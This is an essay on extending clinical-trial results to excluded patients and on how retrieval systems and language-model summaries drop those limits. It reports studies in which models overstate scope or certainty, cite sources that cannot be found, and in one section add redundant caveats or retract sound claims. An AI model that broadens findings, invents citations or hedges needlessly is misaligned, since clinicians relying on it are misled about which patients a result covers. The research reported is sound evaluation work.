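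The INVICTUS trial compared rivaroxaban with a vitamin K antagonist in 4,531 patients with atrial fibrillation and rheumatic heart disease. Their mean age was 50.5, about twenty years younger than in the original DOAC trials, and 72% were women. Patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, but the people who judged the outcomes did not. The investigators expected to show that rivaroxaban was no worse. Shoamanesh, Connolly and colleagues report in *Rivaroxaban in Rheumatic Heart Disease–Associated Atrial Fibrillation* that 560 patients on rivaroxaban had a stroke, another clot, a heart attack or a death from vascular or unknown causes, compared with 446 on the vitamin K antagonist. The two groups were nearly equal in size. Patients on rivaroxaban survived an average of 72 days less over the period analysed. Major bleeding did not differ significantly between the groups.

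This result still lacks a good explanation. Strokes account for only part of the difference. Most of the extra deaths were sudden or due to heart failure, which the choice between two blood thinners should hardly affect. More patients stopped taking rivaroxaban than the older drug, and patients on the older drug saw clinic staff regularly for blood tests. Either difference may have contributed. A cardiologist writing in Medicine Today (2022) called the outcomes behind the result "unexpected and hard to explain", but credited the guidelines of the time for not assuming the drugs were equivalent.

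The original trials did include frail older people, though in small numbers. The Dutch FRAIL-AF trial was designed to show that switching frail patients from a vitamin K antagonist to a DOAC would reduce bleeding. Joosten, van Doorn and colleagues report in *Safety of Switching from a Vitamin K Antagonist* (2024) that 101 of the 662 patients who switched had a major or otherwise clinically relevant bleed within a year, compared with 62 of the 661 who did not. The investigators stopped the trial when a planned check showed that it could no longer demonstrate a benefit. The hazard ratio for clots was 1.26 (confidence interval 0.60 to 2.61), so switching might have substantially lowered or raised the risk of clots.

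Nicolau, Giugliano and colleagues (2025), in *Outcomes in Older Patients After Switching to a Newer Anticoagulant or Remaining on Warfarin*, looked for similar patients inside four of the original trials. They found 5,913 participants who were frail, aged 75 or over and already used to a vitamin K antagonist, and compared them with 52,721 who did not meet all three conditions. The figures are hazard ratios for a standard-dose DOAC against warfarin, so a value below 1 favours the DOAC:

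| Outcome | Frail, 75 or over, used to the older drug | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke or a clot elsewhere | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Death | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Major bleeding | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Bleeding in the gut | 1.83 | 1.23 |

The protection against stroke was almost unchanged, but the advantage in major bleeding disappeared. DOACs still reduced fatal bleeding and bleeding inside the skull in both groups. Nicolau and colleagues therefore consider a DOAC a reasonable choice for such patients, but FRAIL-AF is an argument against switching them to one.

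The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. *Navigating Anticoagulation Decisions in Atrial Fibrillation and Frailty Comorbidity* notes that rivaroxaban made up half of the DOACs in FRAIL-AF. The meta-analysis in *Switching from Vitamin K Antagonists to Direct Oral Anticoagulants* (Karakasis, Gómez-Huelgas and colleagues, 2026) includes American health records in which patients who switched to rivaroxaban did worse than those who stayed on warfarin, and patients who switched to apixaban did better. FRAIL-AF's patients were also about three years older on average, and the two studies measured frailty differently.

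People who have taken warfarin for years without trouble are a selected group, like trial participants who have come through a trial run of the drug before randomisation. A Korean study selected further by including only frail patients who had had no major bleed or clot during up to 32 months on warfarin. PACE-CME's *Switching to DOACs associated with higher bleeding risk* (2026) reports that the 3,349 who then switched to DOACs had more bleeding (hazard ratio 1.36), more clots (1.61) and more deaths (1.20) than the 9,112 who stayed on warfarin. Doctors chose whom to switch, and may have chosen patients because they were already getting worse, so these figures can't show that switching caused the difference.

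European guideline writers responded cautiously to FRAIL-AF. *Atrial Fibrillation as a Geriatric Syndrome* quotes their recommendation that staying on the older drug "may be considered" for stable patients aged 75 or over "with polypharmacy" (taking many medicines). Even this extends the result a little, because FRAIL-AF selected patients for frailty, which often goes with polypharmacy but isn't the same thing.

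### Spironolactone without the blood tests

The RALES trial, published in 1999, tested spironolactone in 1,663 people with severe heart failure. Over about two years, 35% of patients on spironolactone died, compared with 46% on placebo. Spironolactone makes the body retain potassium, and too much potassium can stop the heart. The investigators therefore excluded people with high potassium or badly impaired kidneys, kept most patients on about 25 mg a day, and checked everyone's potassium every four weeks at first and less often later. Serious potassium excess occurred in 2% of patients on spironolactone and 1% on placebo.

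Doctors in the Canadian province of Ontario took up the drug almost at once. Juurlink and colleagues (2004) traced what followed in the health records of people aged 66 or over. They concentrated on patients who had recently been in hospital with heart failure and were taking an ACE inhibitor, a common heart drug that also raises potassium. Per 1,000 such patients:

| | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
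| Prescriptions for spironolactone | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for high potassium | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with those admissions | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Compared with the earlier trend, they estimated 560 extra admissions and 73 extra deaths in hospital across the province in 2001.

This observational study compared one period with another, and other treatments for heart failure changed in the same years. The sharp rise just after RALES makes spironolactone the most likely cause, but the study can't separate the effects of older patients, weaker kidneys, higher doses and missed blood tests. Juurlink and colleagues also found no fall in deaths from all causes, but this is limited evidence against the drug because a benefit would be easy to miss in a comparison over time. If about 115 more patients in every 1,000 took spironolactone and each had the full 30% reduction in the risk of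 death, deaths in the whole group would fall by only 3.5%.

A study from Tayside in Scotland suggests that monitoring was important. Wei and colleagues (2010) found that prescribing also rose steeply there after RALES, without a matching rise in hospital admissions for high potassium. Doctors were testing their patients' blood more often too. The benefit in RALES came from a drug given with a schedule of blood tests, so an assistant that passes on the 30% reduction without mentioning the tests is recommending a different treatment.

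### A sepsis protocol in Lusaka

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. In 2001, Rivers and colleagues reported that six hours of intensive early treatment reduced deaths in hospital from 46.5% to 30.5% among 263 patients at one emergency department in Detroit. The treatment combined large amounts of fluid, drugs to raise blood pressure and blood transfusions, all guided by close measurement. Guidelines around the world soon recommended similar care.

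Andrews and colleagues (2017) tested a simplified version at the main teaching hospital in Lusaka, Zambia. They randomly assigned 212 adults with sepsis and low blood pressure to the protocol or to usual care, and analysed 209. The patients' mean age was 37, and about 90% had HIV. In the first six hours, the protocol group received a median of 3.5 litres of fluid and the usual-care group received 2.0 litres. In the protocol group, 48% of patients died in hospital, compared with 33% in the usual-care group, a difference of about one extra death for every seven patients treated with the protocol.

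Too much fluid can flood the lungs, and breathing did worsen more often in the protocol group. A well-equipped hospital can put such patients on ventilators, but the hospital in Lusaka had very few intensive care beds. Excess fluid without enough intensive care is the most natural explanation for the extra deaths, though the trial did not test it. The Lusaka patients also had different infections from the Detroit patients, and many were malnourished.

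Three much larger trials in the United States, Britain, and Australia and New Zealand later cast doubt on the original result, finding that the Detroit protocol saved no more lives than the usual care of the time. The harm in Lusaka is therefore not a clear example of a sound result failing in a new setting. But the protocol did no comparable harm in the richer hospitals, so either the setting or the patients probably made it dangerous in Lusaka.

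### Extensions that held

Dapagliflozin began as a diabetes drug, one of the SGLT2 inhibitors, which lower blood sugar by making the kidneys pass more of it into the urine. Trials in people with diabetes had shown fewer hospital admissions for heart failure. The DAPA-HF trial (McMurray and colleagues, 2019) then enrolled 4,744 people with heart failure, whether or not they had diabetes. Over a median of 18 months, worsening heart failure or death from cardiovascular causes occurred in 16.3% of patients on dapagliflozin and 21.2% on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.73 in the 2,605 participants without diabetes and 0.75 in those with it.

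Someone who knew only that the drug lowers blood sugar would reasonably have expected less benefit in people with normal blood sugar. Under a rule against extending the result, those patients would have gone without an effective drug until the trial results came out.

Single cases cannot show how often effects vary. In *Treatment effect modification due to comorbidity*, Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2023) analysed individual records of 128,331 people from 120 industry-sponsored drug trials covering 22 conditions. They counted how many other long-term illnesses each participant had from a list of 21. Within each trial, they estimated whether the drug's effect changed with this count, adjusting for age and sex, and then pooled the estimates for each type of drug. They repeated the analysis for the six most common other illnesses in each condition, and for measurements such as kidney function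 and body mass index. They found no evidence that any of these factors changed how well the drugs worked.

This is more reassuring for some drugs than for others. For most conditions, Hanlon and colleagues expressed the change in a drug's effect per extra illness as a fraction of the smallest difference that matters to patients. For SGLT2 inhibitors in diabetes, the change was 0.004, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.02. Even with five extra illnesses, the drug's effect on blood sugar would probably weaken by no more than a tenth of the smallest difference that matters. For corticosteroids in asthma, the interval ran from −1.07 to 0.54, so a single extra illness could change the effect by enough to matter to patients.

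The study by Hanlon and colleagues is often a better guide to symptoms and laboratory values than to survival. Twenty of its analyses compared absolute changes in measurements such as blood sugar or lung function. Only 17 trials, with 11,624 participants, counted events such as fractures, clots and bleeds, and for these the analysis used relative effects. So only a small part of the data bears on the common assumption that relative risks stay constant. Few participants had more than three extra illnesses, and the researchers limit their conclusion to "modest levels of comorbidities".

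They also warn that a treatment's net benefit can vary between patients even when its effect is constant. After a heart attack, two anti-clotting drugs generally do more good than one, despite the extra bleeding. People who also have chronic lung disease are more likely than others to die of heart disease, which favours taking both drugs, but they are also more likely to die of something else before the second drug can help.

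Published subgroup findings are little help in finding the exceptions. Gao and colleagues compared 166 pooled analyses of patient-level data with their protocols and found that only 32 reported exactly the planned subgroup analyses. A typical protocol planned six. If a treatment worked equally well in everyone, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false difference about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Readers can't correct for this if they don't know which tests went unreported.

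### How many patients are outside the trials

*RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) collects estimates of how many patients typical eligibility criteria exclude. By these estimates, the criteria rule out 63% of people with lupus, 86% of outpatients with depression from antidepressant trials, and up to 88% of candidates for trials in the earliest stage of Alzheimer's disease. The share of cardiovascular trials that exclude people with chronic kidney disease rose from 66% to 79% over twenty years.

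Seale, Gebski and Keech (2004) pointed out in *Generalising the results of trials to clinical practice* that over 160,000 people had taken part in trials of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, but that almost all of these trials excluded people with significant kidney or liver disease. Two later trials, 4D and AURORA, tested statins in people on dialysis. Cholesterol fell as expected, but the drugs did not significantly reduce the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The statins caused these patients no obvious harm, but taking them meant an extra daily pill for little or no benefit.

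An exclusion rate measures how many patients are unstudied, but it doesn't show how many of them would respond differently. Cancer researchers have tried to estimate this by emulating trials in patient records. They select patients who received the treatments that a trial compared, apply or loosen the trial's eligibility criteria, and compare survival after adjusting for recorded differences between patients.

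Liu and colleagues (2021) used a tool called Trial Pathfinder to test the eligibility criteria of ten lung cancer trials. Many common exclusions, such as those based on laboratory values, hardly affected the estimated benefit. When the researchers kept only the useful criteria, the number of eligible patients more than doubled on average and the treatments looked no less effective.

Orcutt and colleagues (2025) emulated 11 trials in four types of cancer and used machine learning to sort patients by how long they were likely to live. Patients with a good or middling outlook gained about as much survival time as the trial participants had, but those with a poor outlook gained much less.

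Part of that shortfall may be arithmetic, because the same relative effect adds less time when survival is shorter. Suppose a drug lowers a constant death rate by 30% in everyone. Median survival then rises from 12 months to about 17 in one patient group, and from 6 months to about 8.6 in a sicker group. The sicker patients gain half as much time, and they may suffer more from the side effects.

Emulations also lack randomisation. Doctors tend to give demanding treatments to patients who seem strong enough, and the records may not show what the doctor saw. Yang and colleagues advise that when the data omit important reasons for choosing a treatment, the right conclusion may be that the data cannot answer the question. The two emulation studies are useful for deciding which exclusions to question, but they are weaker evidence than RE-ALIGN or DAPA-HF about what a treatment does in the excluded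 patients.

### Why there is no overall failure rate

The tested cases don't show what share of all extensions fail, because investigators seldom spend years checking an extension that nobody doubts. Suppose that doctors make 1,000 extensions, of which 900 are routine and fail 2% of the time, and 100 are doubtful and fail 40% of the time. The true failure rate is 5.8%. If investigators test 20 of the doubtful extensions and 5 of the routine ones, they would expect about 8 failures in 25, or 32%.

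The choice of which extensions to test can also make failure look rarer than it is. Companies fund many of these trials and have reason to choose groups in which they expect their drug to succeed, although Bayer, which sells rivaroxaban, funded INVICTUS and got a bad result. The most alarming extensions may never be tested because an ethics committee would refuse to approve the trial. Others fail in ordinary practice without anyone noticing. Without Ontario's linked records, the patients admitted with high potassium would have looked like isolated cases.

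The word "failure" covers different results. Rivaroxaban did worse than the older drug in rheumatic heart disease, though not necessarily worse than no treatment. Statins did little for people on dialysis, and the sepsis protocol was followed by more deaths. Anyone counting failures would have to decide whether to treat these results alike, and how to classify the result in frail patients on a DOAC, who kept the protection against stroke but not the lower risk of bleeding.

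### What separates the failures from the successes

In most of the failures, the original result had depended on something that was missing or different in the new group. Dabigatran had worked against clots that form in pooled blood, but clots on a mechanical valve form on an artificial surface. Spironolactone had been safe when patients' potassium was tested regularly. The patients in FRAIL-AF had already tolerated the older drug, so a DOAC had less room to improve on it. Dapagliflozin's effect on heart failure, however, did not depend on patients having diabetes.

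That was harder to see before DAPA-HF, when the drug's benefit seemed to depend on diabetes because its known action was on blood sugar. One clue to the contrary was that SGLT2 inhibitors had reduced heart failure admissions within months in the diabetes trials, sooner than better blood sugar control would explain. There was no comparable clue in rheumatic heart disease, and INVICTUS shows that an extension can fail for reasons nobody had thought to check.

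Safety often carried over less well than the intended benefit. Frail patients in the DOAC trials lost an advantage in bleeding but kept the effect on stroke, and the visible harm in Ontario came from a side effect that was kept rare in RALES. Hanlon and colleagues' reassuring results also mostly concern how well drugs work, not the harm they do. There are exceptions to this pattern, since DOACs were also worse than warfarin at preventing clots on mechanical valves.

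An assistant can't know how a future trial in patients like the one it is asked about would turn out, but it can find out why the original trial excluded them, what monitoring and equipment the treatment relied on, and whether the patient would be starting a treatment or giving up one that works. The exclusion of patients with mechanical valves and RALES's schedule of potassium tests had both been published before the extensions that had bad outcomes.

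## How a study's limits drop out in retrieval and summary

An assistant can use a trial's published exclusions and monitoring schedule only if they are in the text it answers from. In a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, retrieval can miss a study of the relevant patients, and the model can then leave out who was enrolled when it summarizes the studies it did retrieve.

### Why the wrong patients can rank high

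A RAG system ranks passages by how closely their vectors match the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (x · y) ÷ (|x| × |y|)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers, and |x| is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

In this invented example, each text's vector has three numbers, which measure how much the text concerns edoxaban, bleeding and frailty. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, none with a plain meaning. The clinician has asked about bleeding on edoxaban in a severely frail patient.

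| Text | Edoxaban | Bleeding | Frailty | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician's question | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Main result of a large edoxaban trial | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Study of several blood thinners in frail people | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.89 |
| General advice on caring for frail people | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.42 |

The main trial result ranks first because it closely matches the question on the drug and the outcome, although few of the trial's patients were frail. Frailty is one of several features in the ranking formula, even though it may determine the answer to the clinician's question.

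A highly ranked passage may not address the point at issue. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) had language models check 1,752 biomedical and health claims with the help of abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical research. When a claim's source article was known, the search ranked that article in the top ten only 22% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' verdicts scored an average of 0.33 when the models saw only the claim and 0.34 when they also saw the retrieved abstracts. When given the correct evidence, the same models averaged 0.65, so they could use good evidence, but the search rarely provided it.

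Abstracts that all resemble the question can also disagree. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions from Australian patient leaflets and found that answers became less accurate when very similar abstracts contradicted each other. Some apparent contradictions in medicine arise because the studies enrolled different patients. The bleeding results of FRAIL-AF and the original DOAC trials, for example, can both be correct, but a model can't explain why they differ if it loses the details of who was enrolled.

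### What experts found in the retrieved passages

The most detailed check of medical RAG so far is *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, November 2025). It used 100 real questions from patients and 100 long case questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval. The search returned 16 passages per question from PubMed, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements about the passages, the citations and the 800 answers.

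The experts called a passage relevant if it supported, even partly, at least one statement that a correct answer had to contain. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage among their 16. Together, the passages for a question supported about a third of the necessary statements. For the exam-style cases, 15% of passages were relevant, compared with 28% for the patients' questions. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the dense detail about history and symptoms in the exam cases. If so, a clinician who carefully describes an unusual patient may get poorer search results than one who asks a short general question.

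The models also often cited irrelevant passages and missed relevant ones. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available. For Llama, the figures were 43% and 28%. More than a third of Llama's references were to sources outside the retrieved set, and the researchers could not find about three quarters of these online.

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell from 68% to about 62%. But 97% of its individual statements were correct when they cited a relevant passage, and 95% were correct when they cited an irrelevant one. The correct statements with irrelevant citations presumably came from the model's training. Even if such a statement is true, a clinician who checks the cited source may not find out which patients it applies to.

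Kim and colleagues then tried two remedies. They trained a filter on the experts' judgements to discard irrelevant passages, and they used the model's first answer as a new search query. Each remedy gave uneven results when used alone. Combining them made Llama more accurate than it was without retrieval, by up to 12 percentage points on one set of multiple-choice questions and 8.2 on another. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two sets but did not improve on three easier ones.

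Both models are now old, and newer systems may search better, but the definition of relevance is a more lasting problem. If a correct answer about the 88-year-old has to mention that edoxaban caused less major bleeding than warfarin in ENGAGE, a passage with the overall result would count as relevant even if it didn't mention frailty. The true share of passages about the right kind of patient could be lower than 22%, and a filter trained on these judgements wouldn't necessarily learn to remove the others. Filtering by the patient's condition would need different training data. Rewriting the query could also make the search worse if the model's first answer had ignored her frailty.

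### Three ways a summary broadens a result

Even if the search is perfect, the text the model summarises may already lack detail. *Trial Files* describes a service that summarised new trials for clinicians by giving an OpenAI model each trial's abstract. An abstract has no room for a trial's full list of eligibility criteria, so most of them were probably missing from the model's input.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined how models handle the limits in the text, looking for three changes in how a summary states a result. This sentence from an invented trial serves as an example: "Over 24 weeks, 64% of the participants who took 30 mg of the drug had fewer migraines, compared with 45% of those on placebo."

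| Change | The sentence afterwards | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| From a quantified claim to a generic one | "People with migraine benefit from the drug." | How many benefited, at what dose, and compared with what |
| From past to present tense | "64% of patients who take 30 mg of the drug have fewer migraines, compared with 45% on placebo." | That these figures describe one group of people over 24 weeks |
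| From description to recommendation | "Doctors should offer the drug to people with migraine." | That the trial measured an effect and did not decide who should be treated |

A generic claim is a present-tense statement about a whole category, without a qualifier such as "some", "most" or "64%". It is ambiguous, since "people with migraine benefit" could mean that nearly all of them do or only a modest majority. Because generic claims are always in the present tense, the first two changes often occur together.

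In one real example, an abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. It specified two weekly doses and a period of 26 weeks, and reported no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary kept the population but left out the doses, the comparator and the duration. In another example, the abstract compared two drugs for preventing clots in people who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. LLaMA's summary extended the result to hip and knee replacement in general, which would seem to include someone who needs a new hip after a fracture.

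### How often the models did it

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. They started in January 2024 with four models then in wide use and added six newer ones in March 2025. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Some models also summarised 100 full articles reporting clinical studies. Two researchers marked each text as "generalised" if its results contained a generic claim, a present-tense claim or a recommendation, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and mostly agreed.

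Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. The table shows how many more of each model's summaries were generalised. LLaMA 3.3, for example, produced 89 generalised summaries with the simple request, 69 more than the number of generalised abstracts.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
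| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested |

The paper's best-known figure, that models over-generalised in 26% to 73% of cases, covers only DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. Claude models ranged from −1% to 20%, and none differed significantly from the original abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 were practically level, so not every Claude model was clearly better than its rivals.

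When models were told not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised summary were 1.9 times as high as with the simple request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The increase was largest for DeepSeek, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalised less often. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, but they did not test this. Telling the models to work step by step made no significant difference.

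They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At a temperature of 0, where the model nearly always picks the most likely word, the odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower than at 0.7. People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't change this setting.

The human comparison for the full articles came from NEJM Journal Watch, which publishes short summaries of clinical research written by experts for doctors. These summaries were about as restricted as the articles themselves. Taken together, the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the human summaries' odds of being generalised (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the number of generalised summaries divided by the number of restricted ones. If 30% of the human summaries were generalised, for example, this ratio would put the models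 at about 68%, a little over twice as often rather than nearly five times. The comparison included no Claude models.

### Broader than the text, but not always wrong

Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source but did not check whether the broader claim was true. They acknowledge that generalising is a normal part of science and sometimes the clearest way to state a result. The generic claim "Edoxaban causes less major bleeding than warfarin" is an over-extension for the severely frail 88-year-old but not for the 72-year-old with high blood pressure and diabetes.

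Some of the difference is also due to style. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were generalised, compared with 88 of the 100 from the science journals. Leading medical journals commonly report results in the past tense, so a model that only changes "reduced" to "reduces" gets a worse score on their abstracts. But GPT-4 Turbo also changed more than tense. In summarising all 200 abstracts, it turned a limited claim into a generic one 51 times, past tense into present 41 times, and a description into a recommendation only 5 times.

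The method can also miss a dropped limit. "In the trial, participants who took the drug had fewer migraines" counts as restricted, though it omits the dose, the duration and the comparison with placebo. A generic claim may still specify the population, as the dulaglutide summary did. The figures therefore measure how broadly models phrase results, which is related to how often they drop eligibility criteria and doses but doesn't measure it directly.

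Scientists over-generalise too. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) cites several analyses in which researchers used generic claims for findings from small or unrepresentative samples. A model that summarises such a paper faithfully will repeat the over-generalisation, and Peters and Chin-Yee's method would not detect it. Similarly, an assistant that accurately repeated the published conclusion about severe frailty in ENGAGE could still mislead the woman's doctor unless it also gave the number of patients and the confidence interval.

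Whether models summarize studies worse than people do depends on which people they are compared with. Experts write Journal Watch for other experts, while press officers with a finding to promote might do no better than the models. Even so, a clinician who asks an assistant about a trial would expect a summary closer to Journal Watch than to a press release.

### What newer models do

The models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study date from 2023 to early 2025, and several generations have followed. Later studies address many of the same questions without simply repeating the test.

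For *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) selected 200 completed trials in cancer, mental health and diabetes from the US trial registry. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote separate summaries of every trial for clinicians, patients and insurers, 1,800 in all. Williams instructed the models to use only the trial record and to say when information was missing. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries scored worst on avoiding claims that went beyond the trial's data, with an average of 1.55, and averaged 2.29 on numerical and factual accuracy.

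Williams also used an automatic check, in which another model estimated how well the record supported each sentence. Its scores had essentially no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). When Williams added related abstracts to the prompt, the automatic score rose by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the check didn't track unsupported claims, the most common fault, that rise doesn't show whether they became rarer. One annotator and 51 summaries are also too few to rank the three models. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) found a similar weakness in scoring. The specialists' ratings showed only a small gap between summaries by experts and by models from early 2025, but their written comments described larger differences in clinical relevance and interpretation.

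The record Williams gave the models contained the title, a short description, the phase, the number of participants, the treatments and the outcomes. It had no field for eligibility criteria, even though Williams's own standard for a clinician's summary includes how the trial selected its patients. If the short description didn't mention the exclusions, a model could only omit or invent them.

Peters and colleagues tested how people and models read generic claims. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as that statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events, and wrote each in generic, past-tense and hedged forms. 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to everyone. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

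*Generics in science communication* reports that biomedical researchers rated generic claims 0.48 points narrower than laypeople did, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points broader and DeepSeek 0.53 points broader. DeepSeek's ratings were therefore about one point broader than the researchers'. When asked to choose the best wording for a statistically significant result of medium size, only 6% of people preferred "XYZ is an effective treatment", but ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time, sometimes explaining that the wording was confident and easy to use. Most people preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", as did DeepSeek.

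The model was rating sentences rather than summarising trials, and 50 runs of one model are not equivalent to 50 independent readers. Still, the result suggests one reason why generic claims are so common in models' summaries. If a model treats "statins reduce" as the natural way to report a finding, it will tend to write that unless its prompt or training discourages it.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied a related problem: whether models preserve the certainty of a text. A claim can gain certainty without gaining scope, as when "may reduce bleeding in frail patients" becomes "reduces bleeding in frail patients". The models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model, which the researchers had checked against 129 human judges, compared each rewrite with its original. Most models raised the certainty more often than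 they lowered it. When rewriting findings as news, the models changed the certainty in 44% to 75% of cases, compared with 24% for existing news stories by human writers, though Belem and colleagues warn that this comparison is not controlled.

Later results undermine some of the advice that followed the 2025 study. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* repeats Peters and Chin-Yee's suggestions to use Claude, to prompt for past-tense reporting and, for programmers, to lower the temperature. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 made changes in certainty more common, mostly by adding certainty. Claude models no longer had the lowest rates either. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 46%, though GPT-5.4 lowered it more often than it raised it. The older findings on scope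 may still hold, because scope is different from certainty, but they need to be tested on a current model before anyone relies on them for that model.

When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty, the share of news versions that changed the certainty fell from 64% to 42%. The remaining errors were more evenly split between too much certainty and too little.

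The newest GPT models can be too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the papers' claims and retracted another 8%, compared with 12% and under 1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Asking for scientific accuracy also had this effect, but asking only for polish did not. In a 2025 study, asking for accuracy had made most models' summaries broader. The later study did not test summaries of trials, so the tasks differ too much to show that the effect has reversed.

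Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students compared a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes with the full papers, and when they agreed about a retraction, they usually judged it warranted. The added qualifications were less useful. Of 60 that the students checked from three models, both judged 36 redundant and 16 warranted.

Every summary leaves something out, and Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that what matters is whether readers can recover the missing context. The 88-year-old's doctor needs to know how few of the trial's participants were severely frail, and where to find those participants' results. A warning that "results may not apply to all patients" would not provide this, since it is true of every trial.

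## How models match evidence to a particular patient

An assistant with an accurate summary of a trial still has to apply it to the clinician's patient. It has to identify which facts about the patient matter, find the rule that the evidence supports, check that the rule covers this patient, and give advice no more confident than the result justifies.

These steps can fail separately. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models which of several painkillers needed a lower dose because of a 73-year-old man's kidney function. His creatinine clearance was 52 ml/min. One option was tramadol, which older adults should take at a reduced dose if their clearance is below 30 ml/min. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted his clearance and wrote that none of the drugs needed a lower dose. It then added that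 tramadol can build up in people with impaired kidneys and gave tramadol as its final answer.

That question could be checked against a published threshold, but there is no such rule for the severely frail 88-year-old who might take edoxaban, only a trial that included few patients like her.

### Facts that models overlook

Long medical records make it harder for a model to notice a fact that is already in the prompt. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,547 multiple-choice questions built from the hospital records of 584 patients in the United States. Each question gives the patient's history, allergies and usual medicines, then a timeline of test results, scans and earlier prescriptions. The model must choose which of about seven drugs, each with a dose and route, suit the patient at that moment.

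The correct options are the drugs that the hospital's doctors prescribed. A language model produced the wrong options by reconstructing the reasoning behind a real prescription, ignoring or changing one step, and prescribing again. For a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, ignoring the allergy leads to a penicillin-type antibiotic, which only someone who has read the patient's record can rule out.

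None of the 16 models chose exactly the right set of drugs in more than half of the questions. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a blood thinner made from heparin, for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose concentrated glucose for a patient whose blood sugar was already high. Chen and colleagues repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt in 137 cases where two smaller Gemini models had chosen a drug the patient was allergic to. In 117 of them, the model no longer chose such a drug. The models could evidently identify which drugs an allergy ruled out, but failed to apply the allergy information when it was in a long record.

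Repeating the list also drew the models' attention to the fact that mattered, which a clinician with an unusual patient may not know in advance. Frailty is even harder because it seldom has its own heading in the record, so an assistant may have to infer it from many separate problems. Models also made inference errors. For example, GPT-5.4 chose intravenous magnesium, which the kidneys remove from the body, for a patient whose blood tests suggested poor kidney function.

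Sometimes the patient's record doesn't contain a fact the model needs. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials, using fixed rules for missing information. For example, a rule might require the model to assume that a patient does not have a rare illness if the record never mentions it. Even when a separate step had applied the right rule to each missing fact, the models followed the rules in only 71–81% of cases. An assistant may therefore fail to follow an instruction about what to do when the clinician hasn't mentioned kidney function.

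### Knowing a guideline and using it

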